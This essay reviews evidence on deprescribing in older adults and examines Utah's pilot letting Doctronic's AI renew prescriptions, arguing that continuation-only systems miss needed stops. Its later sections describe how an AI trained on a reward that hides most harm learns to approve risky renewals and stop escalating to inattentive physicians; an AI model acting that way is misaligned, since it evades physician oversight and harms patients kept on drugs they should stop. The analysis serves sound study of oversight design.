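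Six months later, 27% of the brochure group had stopped taking their sedatives, compared with 5% of the others. *A consumer-targeted, pharmacist-led, educational intervention to reduce inappropriate medication use* (Martin, Tamblyn and colleagues, 2015) reports a number needed to treat of four, meaning that one more person stopped for every four who received the brochure. That is a large effect for a mailed brochure, but people who agree to join a trial about their sedatives may be more willing than most to stop taking them.

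The same group then ran D-PRESCRIBE, in which pharmacists gave patients a brochure and also sent their doctors a written opinion with the evidence. The trial included 489 older people taking one of several unsuitable drugs. After six months, 43% of those in the intervention group had stopped taking the drug, compared with 12% of those under usual care.

Prompts aimed only at doctors have had smaller effects. Lauffenburger, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, randomised 201 primary care physicians at a Massachusetts academic centre. Their 1,146 patients were 65 or older and took benzodiazepines, other sleeping pills or at least two anticholinergics, a group of drugs that can cause confusion and falls. In the group the researchers call precommitment, physicians saw a message at the patient's first visit asking them to start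 discussing stopping the medicine, and another at the next visit encouraging them to stop it. At the first visit, a second group saw a message encouraging them to stop the medicine, followed by an inbox reminder four weeks later. The remaining physicians carried on as usual.

| Outcome | Precommitment | Message and reminder | Usual care |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least one medicine deprescribed | 36.8% | 34.3% | 26.8% |
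| Physician actively stopped a medicine | 26.9% | 26.4% | 18.4% |
| No further order for a medicine | 14.5% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Physician ordered a taper | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Patient died | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.8% |

Deprescribing was 40% more likely in the precommitment group than under usual care (95% confidence interval 14% to 73%) and 26% more likely in the reminder group (1% to 57%). The adjusted absolute differences were 10.4 and 6.5 percentage points. For roughly every ten patients whose doctors received the precommitment messages, one more patient had a medicine deprescribed than under usual care. Even in that group, more than six in ten patients had no medicine deprescribed during an average follow-up of about ten months.

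The gain came almost entirely from physicians who actively stopped a drug, as shown in the second, third and fourth rows of the table, which come from Lauffenburger's presentation of the trial. Prescriptions that lapsed were about as common with messages as without. The presentation also reports no significant effect on the total number of pills prescribed or the total dose of sedatives, so a higher rate of deprescribing doesn't guarantee that patients took less. Lauffenburger suggests that some doctors may have substituted one drug for another, and that the estimates were imprecise.

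The timing of a prompt may matter too. The two kinds of message came from an earlier trial that compared 15 versions of an alert. Some appeared when the physician opened the patient's chart for a visit, and others when she was about to order the drug. After the first stage, the researchers kept the five most successful versions, all of which appeared when the chart was opened. The ranking is rough, because only eight physicians had tried each version, but it suggests that doctors are harder to divert once they have decided to prescribe. If so, renewal would be a poor time to raise the question.

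*Development of high risk geriatric polypharmacy electronic clinical quality measures* describes a pilot that alerted physicians when they renewed or prescribed certain high-risk drugs. The alerts prompted them to commit to dealing with the problem at the next visit, to give a reason for the prescription, or both. The request to commit appeared an average of 1.7 times a week per physician, probably rarely enough that most would read it. However, the medical education site Omnicuris describes a large trial in which record-system messages about overtreated diabetes in older people often did not change what clinicians did.

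### Does stopping improve health?

It is much easier to show that a medication review leads to stopping medicines than to show that stopping them makes patients healthier. The OPERAM trial tried to show both. Blum and colleagues enrolled 2,008 people aged 70 or over who had at least three long-term conditions and took at least five medicines, with a median of nine. In the review group, 86% had some inappropriate prescribing. Two months later, at least one recommendation had been carried out for 491 of the 963 patients in that group, usually to stop a drug they didn't need.

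Patients in the review group had similar health outcomes to those under usual care. Over a year, 21.9% of the review group went into hospital because of a problem with their medicines, compared with 22.4% under usual care. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of these admissions in the two groups, was 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.17. This rules out the 30% reduction that the trial was designed to detect, but is consistent with a smaller benefit or a modest harm. Falls and deaths were slightly less common after a review, but chance could easily explain these differences.

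Another European trial, SENATOR, replaced the discussion with a single report. Software checked the medicines of older hospital patients and sent the report to their doctors, who followed about 15% of its advice. Within two weeks, 24.5% of these patients and 24.8% of the comparison group had an adverse drug reaction. Because doctors followed so little of the advice, the result is almost no evidence of whether the advice was good.

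Persaud and colleagues pooled far more evidence, from 118 trials with 417,412 patients. Of the 67 trials that reported on potentially inappropriate medicines, 60 found a greater reduction in the review group. Patients in that group ended up taking an average of 9.4 medicines instead of 9.9. Their risk of hospital admission was 5% lower (confidence interval from 11% lower to 2% higher) and their risk of death was 6% lower (from 15% lower to 4% higher). Persaud and colleagues conclude that reviews probably reduce deaths slightly, may slightly reduce admissions, and may make little or no difference to falls that cause injury or to quality of life.

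Half a medicine is a small change, so a large effect would be surprising. Suppose that an unneeded drug puts 3 more people in every 100 in hospital each year, and that a prompt leads 10 more in every 100 to stop it. Admissions then fall by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 per 100. If 20% of patients would otherwise go into hospital, a trial would have to distinguish 20% from 19.7%. That takes about 280,000 patients in each group by the usual statistical standards, and OPERAM had about 1,000. The figures for harm are invented, but they show how stopping could be well worth it for the people who stop and still make no visible difference to the group.

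Other explanations are possible. Most of the trials followed patients for six months to a year, and Persaud and colleagues point out that some commonly stopped drugs, such as stool softeners, carry little risk. They also note that trials seldom measure the burden of taking medicines, which is part of what patients want to be rid of. Stopping some drugs may not improve health much. The trials can't yet separate these explanations, so H, the harm of a missed stop, is poorly known on average. It must be far larger for a sedative in someone who falls than for a stool softener.

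Smaller reviews don't change this picture much. The 2026 overview *Deprescribing* reports a pooled analysis of 30 hospital studies that found 8% fewer readmissions and no significant effect on deaths. *Evaluating the impact of medication review and deprescribing on prescribing appropriateness* found no difference in the risk of falls in care homes after a few months or after a year. *Impact of Deprescribing Among Older Adults in Primary Care Settings* (Christopher, KC and colleagues, 2026) found fewer falls, but this result comes from only two trials.

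Christopher and colleagues also claim a significant decrease in hospital admissions, but this claim is much less trustworthy. They base it on a risk ratio of 1.40, which would normally mean more admissions, and they get that ratio only by excluding two of the four trials. With all four included, the ratio is 1.04, which is compatible with no effect.

*The feasibility and effect of deprescribing in older adults* (2016) found lower mortality after deprescribing in non-randomised studies but no overall effect in randomised trials. In the non-randomised studies, doctors choose which patients stop, so healthier patients may be more likely to stop. The review did find fewer deaths in randomised trials that tailored advice to each patient, but not in those that gave clinicians general education. A 2024 update, which Persaud and colleagues summarise, again found no substantial reduction in deaths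 overall but a lower death rate with patient-specific advice. This is a reasonable ground for preferring individual review, though subgroup effects often shrink when tested directly.

### Harm from stopping

A trial can also assign patients directly to stop or continue a drug, so doctors who ignore prompts don't dilute the result. James Sheppard and colleagues did this in OPTIMISE, published in 2020. They recruited 569 people aged 80 or over from English general practices. All took at least two blood-pressure drugs and had a systolic pressure below 150, and their GPs thought they could benefit from taking one drug fewer. Half were assigned to stop one drug, and the rest to continue them all.

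In the OPTIMISE trial, 86.4% of patients assigned to stop one blood pressure drug had a systolic pressure below 150 mm Hg after 12 weeks, compared with 87.7% of those who continued as usual. Average pressure was 3.4 mm Hg higher in the group assigned to stop, and about a third of that group had gone back on the medication. Serious adverse events affected 4.3% of the group that stopped and 2.4% of the group that continued, but with so few events the difference could be due to chance. The trial shows that many carefully chosen patients can stop one drug without losing control of their blood pressure, but 12 weeks is too short to find out whether stopping leads to more strokes.

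For frailer patients, the evidence is compatible with stopping preventive drugs being safe, but also with it causing considerable harm. *Deprescribing preventive medications in older adults with advanced frailty* pooled 15 studies of stopping blood-pressure drugs, statins, blood thinners and diabetes drugs, with more than 33,000 participants in total. It reports no association between stopping and a higher risk of death, but its estimate was 15% more deaths after stopping, with a confidence interval from 2% fewer to 35% more. Some of the studies were not randomised, and doctors often stop preventive drugs in people who are already dying, which would make stopping look more dangerous than it is. The results also varied greatly between studies.

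The deaths in the Massachusetts trial also need cautious interpretation. In the reminder group, 3.9% of patients died (about 14 people), compared with 1.8% (about 7) under usual care. The precommitment group had the most deprescribing and the lowest death rate, so stopping medicines probably doesn't explain the difference, though the trial was too small to rule that out. The trial's adverse-event reporting system recorded no serious events in any group, and researchers found the deaths by reading patients' charts. This suggests that an absence of reported events is poor evidence that stopping is safe.

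Bad advice can also lead to wrong stops. *Computer-generated STOPP/START recommendations* (2020) assessed software advice on which drugs hospital patients should start or stop, and rated 61% of it as possibly of low relevance, of no relevance or potentially harmful. Doctors were more likely to follow the recommendations that assessors considered more relevant, so at least some of their refusals reflected good judgement. For example, a sedative may be wrong for someone who falls, but withdrawing it during an acute illness can be worse than waiting until she has recovered.

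## The Utah prescription-renewal pilot

In the trials of stopping medication, software or a brochure gave advice, and a doctor or patient made the decision. Utah is testing software that can make the decision itself, but only when the decision is to continue. The Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions.

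State and federal laws limit prescribing to licensed professionals. But in 2024 Utah's legislature created an office that may temporarily waive particular state rules for a company so that officials can watch how a new technology performs. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) puts the launch in December, whereas later reports usually give January. The agreement lasts 12 months and allows one extension of up to a year. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) still described the service as running in November 2026, so the state has presumably extended the agreement.

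### The medicines on the list

The software may renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It may not renew controlled substances, which US law restricts because people may misuse them. The list of eligible drugs attached to the agreement has 192 entries in nine classes, including blood-pressure tablets, statins, antidepressants, inhalers, contraceptives and blood thinners. News reports usually put the number at 190 or 191. The state has since removed one drug, according to *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical licensing board.

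The ban on controlled substances excludes the benzodiazepines that the EMPOWER trial aimed to stop patients taking. But the list of eligible drugs includes three proton pump inhibitors, among them omeprazole, and several anticholinergics, such as diphenhydramine and oxybutynin. Anticholinergics were one of the drug groups targeted in the Massachusetts trial. The list also includes benzonatate for coughs and ondansetron for nausea. People usually need these two drugs for days rather than months, so a request for another 90 days of either should prompt someone to ask why the patient still needs it.

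### From request to pharmacy

The patient opens an account, learns that she is dealing with an AI, and proves her identity through an outside company. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the picture and searches Surescripts for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.

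The software then asks the patient what the medicine is for, whether it is working, and whether she has noticed side effects. It also asks about her other drugs and supplements, allergies, recent illnesses, and any blood tests the medicine requires. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either sends the renewal to her pharmacy or escalates it to a physician licensed in Utah. The pharmacist can see that an AI issued the renewal and may refer it back to one of Doctronic's physicians. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

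Patients pay $4 per renewal. According to Medical Economics (2026), the company says this covers checking identity and retrieving records. Under the agreement, however, patients are supposed to pay nothing for verification. Patients whose requests the software doesn't clear can have a free video visit, which makes them less likely to run out of tablets because nobody dealt with an escalation.

The software works mainly from pharmacy fill records and the patient's own account. In a JAMA Internal Medicine commentary that Nonalgorithmic summarises, Jaiswal and colleagues note that the public documents don't show it has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see," they write. For example, a patient whose kidneys are failing may feel well and truthfully report no problems.

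The agreement limits how many times a patient can renew a medicine without seeing a clinician, in person or by video. The limit for each drug depends on the accepted standard of care, and the agreement doesn't specify what the visit must cover. It also exempts the software from a telehealth provider's usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it. The company logs every decision for its own reviews and the state's, but the patient's next doctor may not learn why the software kept renewing a drug.

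### Three phases of physician review

Under the agreement, a physician checks every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a physician reviews every decision afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month, with a separate analysis of escalated cases every quarter.

Later accounts differ. Medical Economics reports that the first phase covers 250 decisions in each drug class, after which the software may act alone in that class. Deseret News (2026) reports that the software must refill 250 prescriptions in each of the nine classes, 2,250 in total, before the phase ends. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that only 10% of cases are checked in the second phase. A reviewer who sees one renewal in ten will miss most of the mistakes, and even a complete review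 afterward may come too late to stop the pharmacy from handing over a 90-day supply.

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. The software had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September, so if the requirement is 250 in every class, the first phase can't have ended by then.

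### What the first results show

In May the state published results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report the percentages, which the table scales to 1,000 requests.

| What happened | Requests per 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| **Software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, but a second found the renewal appropriate | 43 |
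| Neither physician found the renewal appropriate | 22 |
| **Software escalated the request** | **280** |
| Physician agreed that it should escalate | 193 |
| Physician called the escalation overly cautious | 87 |

The first physician therefore agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and at least one of two physicians accepted 97%. The second figure could not be lower than the first, because the company sought another opinion only when the first physician objected. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the second judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If that information did not show that a patient started omeprazole in intensive care, both physicians could approve the renewal for the same reason the software did.

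Neither report gives the number of patients who had a medicine stopped, tapered or replaced after escalation. The agreement's benchmarks include the share of requests that the software approves, its agreement with physicians, the speed of renewal and patient satisfaction, but neither this number nor a count of medicines that should have been stopped.

Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines in response to overly cautious escalations. Perfect changes would spare physicians 87 requests in every 1,000, but a generally looser threshold would also let through some of the 193 that physicians wanted to see. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state's office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and adds that reducing it could eventually improve access.

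On 22 October, the broadcaster KUER and the Utah Investigative Journalism Project published data that Doctronic had reported to the state. According to Nonalgorithmic, the service received 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% that it recommended for renewal in the first five months. The two figures may well count different things, since a request can fail before the software makes a recommendation, for instance if it can't read the label.

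The data also included 13 renewals with safety concerns in which both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI. If the AI completed all 13, they made up more than 2% of its completed renewals, which fits the company's figure of 97% agreement. The company also reports no adverse events. Around the third month, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* likewise reported no serious incidents, and rated the risk in disagreements between the software and physicians from none to "minor-to-moderate". The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, though, since deaths in the Massachusetts trial went unreported.

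The state has since asked ten volunteer clinicians to check the company's data. According to the state's slides for the licensing board, clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. The clinicians may all overlook the same unneeded medicine, so this would be a fair standard only for how well the AI imitates them.

### The doctors' objections

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter to suspend the pilot immediately. The board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, had learned of the pilot only after patients could use it. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical reassessment, without which patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". Continuing such a therapy would be a missed stop, but the letter doesn't estimate how often the software would cause one. The letter is dated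 April, but Perrone may have dated it to March because Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, spoke to the board that month.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), Boyd and the head of professional licensing pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal. They also wrote that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They invited the board to look at agreement rates and escalations as data came in. Boyd later said that the two sides had formed a joint working group.

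The state's answer was a good reason not to stop the first phase at once, but a weaker reply to the board's main worry, which was what the software would do once a physician no longer saw each renewal first. The American College of Physicians (2026) pressed this point in June, writing that agreement with reviewers doesn't by itself establish safety and asking for independent evidence on whether the software misses clinically significant problems. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily, which could affect the reviewing physicians whose agreement the state was counting.

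Alan Smith, the board's chair, was particularly concerned about blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He told the Associated Press (in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) that patients' medical situation has often changed when he sees them after six months. Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, judges most of the drugs in the pilot to be low risk in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, but she warns that officials who approve one use of AI may soon end up accepting many more.

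In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (JAMA Health Forum, 2026), Mello credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards but raises concerns about evaluation and accountability. According to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, there was little information on the system's performance at the time and no plan for an independent evaluation after launch. The state's later review partly answers that criticism. Mello also points out that patients who no longer visit a doctor for renewals miss a chance for preventive care.

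Responsibility for a bad renewal is harder to assign than when a doctor signs it. Jaiswal and colleagues list the developer, the contracted physician, the state, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed and capped damages, but Doctronic carries malpractice insurance and the agreement preserves the patient's legal remedies. In a reply to the board quoted in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026), the company stressed that physicians would remain involved throughout.

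### The May memorandum

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out its fullest defence in the memorandum of 6 May, where it considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full electronic record before renewing a prescription. The office accepted that the record would help, but argued that many ordinary renewals are also made without one. It pointed to the queues in primary care, to telehealth companies, which often lack a new patient's previous records, and to pharmacists. In most states a pharmacist who can't reach the prescriber may supply more of a long-term medicine based on the dispensing history alone. Utah allows either 30 days' worth or the quantity last dispensed.

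The comparison is a fair objection to holding software to a standard that human prescribers don't meet, but it is less convincing as evidence that the software is safe. A pharmacist's emergency supply covers a gap until someone can reach the prescriber, whereas Doctronic's software can renew the same medicine several times. The memorandum also acknowledges that the pharmacist may know the patient, that an emergency doctor can examine her, and that recent records matter most in long-term treatment, the kind the pilot handles.

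The office considered three policies:

- **Option A:** by the second visit, the patient must let Doctronic retrieve her record or accept a free video appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic must recommend these steps, but the patient may decline if it records her reason.
- **Option C:** nothing changes.

It chose B, largely to protect access. It cited estimates that 9.7% to 25% of American adults, and 22.1% of those in Utah, have no primary care provider. But a patient without a regular doctor could have satisfied option A by accepting the video appointment, so option A would have excluded fewer people than these figures suggest.

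The office also argued that a compulsory record would add little safety because the list already leaves out the medicines for which a record matters most. But the memorandum's own reasons for wanting a full record include kidney tests for people on metformin, liver tests for people on statins, and a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder in someone taking a common type of antidepressant. All these medicines are on the list, which counts against the office's argument. Nonalgorithmic adds levothyroxine for the thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure, which also need blood tests.

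For a few higher-risk drugs, the office did propose firmer rules, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns.

| Medicine | Proposed safeguard |
| --- | --- |
| Flecainide, for an irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Before each renewal, ask about bleeding, signs of bleeding in the brain, new aspirin or anti-inflammatory painkillers, and invasive procedures; escalate if any answer is yes. Limit the first supply to 30 days, require a physician visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year, and keep current blood tests on file |
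| Corticosteroids such as prednisone, for inflammation | Never renew a short tapering course automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months afterwards |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic for high blood pressure | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 to check blood pressure and the body's salts |

At the day-90 visit for drugs that reduce clotting, the physician must reassess whether the patient still has a reason to take them. Nobody asked that question about the omeprazole, and the memorandum proposes no such visit for it. The memorandum also does not name ticagrelor, another anti-clotting drug on the list. Option B would help the 82-year-old only if she agreed to share her record and Doctronic could obtain the hospital's part of it, or if she took the video appointment and the doctor asked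 the right questions.

The office also wanted Doctronic to delete a clause stating that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and to stop applying its damages cap (the greater of $200 or six months of fees) to renewals. The state's later slides list clearer liability terms, better requirements for records and clarified procedures for certain drugs, so the state seems to have adopted at least part of the package.

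### The estimate of 125,000 deaths

The main argument for the pilot is that going without medicine harms patients. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that non-adherence, or failing to take medicines as prescribed, causes "125,000 preventable deaths" a year in the United States. The memorandum describes non-adherence only as associated with roughly that many deaths. It attributes the estimate to peer-reviewed literature but doesn't explain how it was calculated.

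The number of deaths has circulated for years. In 2012 Meera Viswanathan and colleagues repeated it in the introduction to a review of ways to improve adherence in the Annals of Internal Medicine, presenting it as an existing estimate rather than their own count.

Deaths caused by missed medicines would be difficult to count, because people who take their medicines reliably differ from those who don't in other ways that affect survival. The Coronary Drug Project, a trial in men who had had a heart attack, showed this in 1980. Among men taking a placebo, about 15% of those who took it reliably died within five years, compared with about 28% of those who didn't. The placebo can't have caused the difference, so an estimate that compares adherent with non-adherent patients may include deaths that missed medicines didn't cause.

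Even if the figure of 125,000 deaths were correct, it would greatly overstate what faster renewals could achieve. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in obtaining a prescription, which would be 37,500 deaths, but that share includes patients who can't afford the drug. The total also includes people who have tablets at home and don't take them. Non-adherence isn't always harmful, either. If the woman on omeprazole stopped taking it on her own, she would count as non-adherent, though she might be better off.

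Interrupted treatment can still do serious harm, such as when a patient runs out of a blood thinner. The pilot could show how often faster renewals prevent this, but after three months the state had no robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases. Pavelle describes repeat use as "off the charts", which suggests that patients find the service convenient, but not that they take their medicines more reliably or that each renewal was right.

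### Later pilots

Utah has continued to expand the programme. It has cleared a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) also lists pilots by Nolla and August AI. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have agreed to take part. In its slides, the state asks the licensing board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

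Doctronic has held talks about moving into Arizona and Wyoming. It also hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss in Utah once it has shown the system is safe. According to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That largely leaves the states to decide whether the software may act alone.

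## The argument that continuation-only systems miss stops

Utah has published no count of missed stops, so the claim that a continuation-only system produces them still rests on an argument about how such systems work. The argument has five premises:

1. Continuing is the only decision that the system can complete.
2. Its operator rewards it for completed continuations or for agreeing with reviewers.
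3. Missed stops rarely come back to the operator as a signal that something went wrong.
4. The system often lacks the information that would reveal a reason to stop.
5. Once software handles renewals, nobody else reliably judges whether a medicine should stop.

The conclusion is that missed stops increase. A system with these powers, rewards and blind spots would approve continuing too readily, but this would do little harm if a doctor caught the mistakes soon afterwards. The argument also depends, then, on what other people do.

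### The escalation threshold

Under the earlier rule for escalation, p × H > E, the system should escalate when p is greater than E/H. If a missed stop does 20 times as much harm as an escalation (E = 1 and H = 20), this threshold is 5%, so the system should ask for help even when it is 94% sure that continuing is right.

Now suppose that the reward reflects only a tenth of the harm, because the rest happens where the operator can't see it. In the reward, H is then 2, so the threshold is 50%. A system trained on this reward will approve a renewal that has a 40% chance of being a mistake, even if it estimates that chance accurately.

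If the physician catches the problem only with probability c, the threshold becomes E/(c × H). With c = 0.5, the threshold is 10% if the reward reflects all the harm and 100% if it reflects a tenth of it, in which case the system never escalates. Training a system alongside inattentive physicians can therefore teach it not to consult them.

A high threshold can be appropriate. Taking a stool softener for too long may be only about twice as bad as an escalation, in which case the right threshold is 50%.

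### A thousand renewals

If 80 of 1,000 renewal requests should lead to a stop or a change, a system that approves everything is right 92% of the time but catches none of the 80.

A better system might sort the requests accurately by risk, as follows.

| Chance that the medicine should stop or change | Requests | Number that should |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 600 | 6 |
| 8% | 300 | 24 |
| 40% | 80 | 32 |
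| 90% | 20 | 18 |

The next table compares three policies for these requests, assuming physicians decide every escalated case correctly. An escalation counts as correct only if the medicine should have been stopped or changed. Each policy's total is the harm from missed stops plus 1 unit per escalation.

| Policy | Escalated | Missed stops | Decisions correct | Full cost (H = 20) | Cost counted by the reward (H = 2) |
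| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve everything | 0 | 80 | 92.0% | 1,600 | 160 |
| Escalate above 50% | 20 | 62 | 93.6% | 1,260 | 144 |
| Escalate above 5% | 400 | 6 | 66.8% | 520 | 412 |

The 5% threshold does by far the least harm but has the lowest accuracy, because it escalates 326 requests that were fine. An operator who chose a system by accuracy, or trained it on the reward in the last column, would get the 50% threshold and 62 missed stops.

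The numbers are invented, but they also show how demanding the better policy is. Physicians would have to review 400 of every 1,000 requests. If that overwhelmed them, each further escalation would be a greater burden, and the threshold should rise. More information about each patient would help. With enough, the system could pick out the 24 patients in the 8% group who should stop and approve the other 276 requests.

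A system can miss many stops even when reviewers almost always agree with it. If physicians check the system that approves everything and notice a quarter of its missed stops, they will object to 20 renewals and agree with the other 98%. An agreement rate like Utah's 97% could therefore occur whether the system missed few stops or many.

### What anyone learns after a renewal

In machine learning, the correct answer recorded for a case is its *label*. A dataset has *selective labels* when past human decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail as an example. A court finds out whether a defendant would come back for his hearing only if the judge releases him. The released defendants are not a random sample of all defendants, so a program's accuracy on them may be a poor guide to its accuracy on those kept in jail.

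*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that medical researchers have long studied a similar problem, called *verification bias*. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to certain patients, a study of those patients can misjudge how accurate a cheaper test is.

In a bail decision, the only unknown is what a jailed defendant would have done if released, since he can't miss his hearing while in jail. With a renewal, either choice leaves unknown what would have happened under the other, because continuing a medicine can help or harm a patient and so can stopping it.

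| Decision | What someone may observe | What remains hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approve | Whether the pharmacy fills the prescription and the patient asks again; any complaint or reported injury; a reviewer's opinion, if someone checks | How she would have fared without the medicine; often, whether the original reason still applies |
| Escalate | What the physician decides, and perhaps why | Whether the physician was right |
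| Stop, after a physician's decision | Returning symptoms, withdrawal, or a request to restart | What harm continuing would have done |

A missed stop occurs when a patient keeps taking a medicine she would be better off without. It is hard to detect because no one sees how she would have done if she had stopped. If she falls, her family may blame her age, and if nothing happens, the renewal looks correct. A wrong stop is often easier to notice because her heartburn or high blood pressure returns soon after the last tablet, and she can easily connect it to the change.

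The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic requires the company to report complaints, and any harm resulting from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". This requirement would cover a bleed that a patient wrote to the company about, but probably not one that a hospital treated without asking who had renewed the patient's blood thinner.

The operator can still collect physicians' opinions, but outside an audit it gets them only for requests the system escalates. This is *one-sided feedback*, in which the decision-maker learns whether a decision was correct only after making certain choices.

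### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studied one-sided feedback in its simplest form. A learner sees a series of apples, some rotten, and must taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one. The learner finds out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it, so it could discard good apples forever without detecting the mistake.

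For a renewal system, escalating a request is like tasting the apple, because a physician then gives an answer. Approving is like discarding the apple, even though approval lets the medicine continue. In this comparison, the physician's answer counts as the truth, which favors the system.

An example adapted from *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the missing feedback matters. Suppose exactly one kind of request, out of infinitely many, should lead to a stop, and nobody knows which. If the system learned the right answer after every decision, it could approve everything until its first mistake, which would identify the kind to stop, so it would make at most one mistake. If it learns the answer only when it escalates, approving everything never reveals the mistake. The system has to escalate some requests that look fine, and most of those escalations will be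 needless.

Raman and colleagues prove that in this example even the best method's expected number of mistakes, in the worst case, grows with the square root of the number of requests, so four times as many requests mean about twice as many mistakes. If the example is reversed, so that every kind of request but one should stop, the system can escalate everything until it meets the exception, and it again makes at most one mistake. One-sided feedback is therefore most damaging when stops are rare and approving reveals nothing, which is roughly the case for a renewal system.

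Learning is still possible, because Helmbold and colleagues found a way to adapt any learner designed for full feedback. Suppose the original learner would make at most 5 needless escalations and 5 missed stops. Over T requests, the adapted version's expected number of mistakes is at most 5 + 2√(5T). For 10,000 requests, that is about 452 mistakes instead of 10. This is a worst-case guarantee, so the actual number could be much lower.

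Their method escalates some requests at random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* has since shown that a learner can manage without randomness, but it must still taste apples it expects to be bad. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) adds that, in a simple version of the problem, a learner should make decisions that reveal an outcome readily at first, and more selectively as it collects labels. For renewals, that would mean escalating freely in the early months. Utah's plan to review every decision before moving to samples follows the same logic, provided the reviewers can recognise a missed stop.

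Past records are a poor substitute for this kind of exploration. Statisticians can often correct for missing labels by using labelled cases to represent similar unlabelled ones, but only if every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this condition rarely holds, because some cases seem so easy that people always make the decision that leaves the outcome hidden. A request to continue omeprazole after two years at a steady dose may seem that easy. If nobody ever questions such requests, data on other requests can't show how often the drug should be stopped.

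Physicians may also act on information that the software lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem. A GP might stop a sedative because the patient walked unsteadily into the room, but record only the decision to stop. In the program's training data, that patient would look identical to one who stayed on the drug, with no apparent reason for the different decisions.

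### Escalation as a way out

A continuation-only system can escalate any uncertain case to a physician, and the Utah software escalated 28% of requests in its first five months. The premise that such a system can complete only continuations is therefore true, but by itself it is weak evidence that the system misses stops. If escalation took little time and effort and physicians handled the escalated cases well, the system could support as many correct stops as one with full powers.

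Prescribers seem to regard escalation as essential. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians, three-quarters of them physicians. Most would not permit autonomous prescribing unless the software passed low-confidence cases to a clinician. They also rated such a system as much safer if its confidence was *calibrated*, meaning, for example, that it was right about 90% of the time when it reported 90% confidence. The respondents came from email lists, so they may not represent prescribers in general.

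Calibration isn't enough to find the patients who should stop. In the example of 1,000 renewals, 80 of which are mistakes, a system that gave every request an 8% chance of being a mistake would be perfectly calibrated. But it would escalate every request if the threshold were 5% and none if it were 10%.

LaRocco and colleagues also distinguish doubt caused by a difficult case from doubt caused by too few similar cases in a model's training data. The request from the woman on omeprazole might cause neither. It resembles thousands of others, and the fact that makes it different is in a hospital record the software doesn't have, so the software could be both confident and wrong.

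### Rewards and liability

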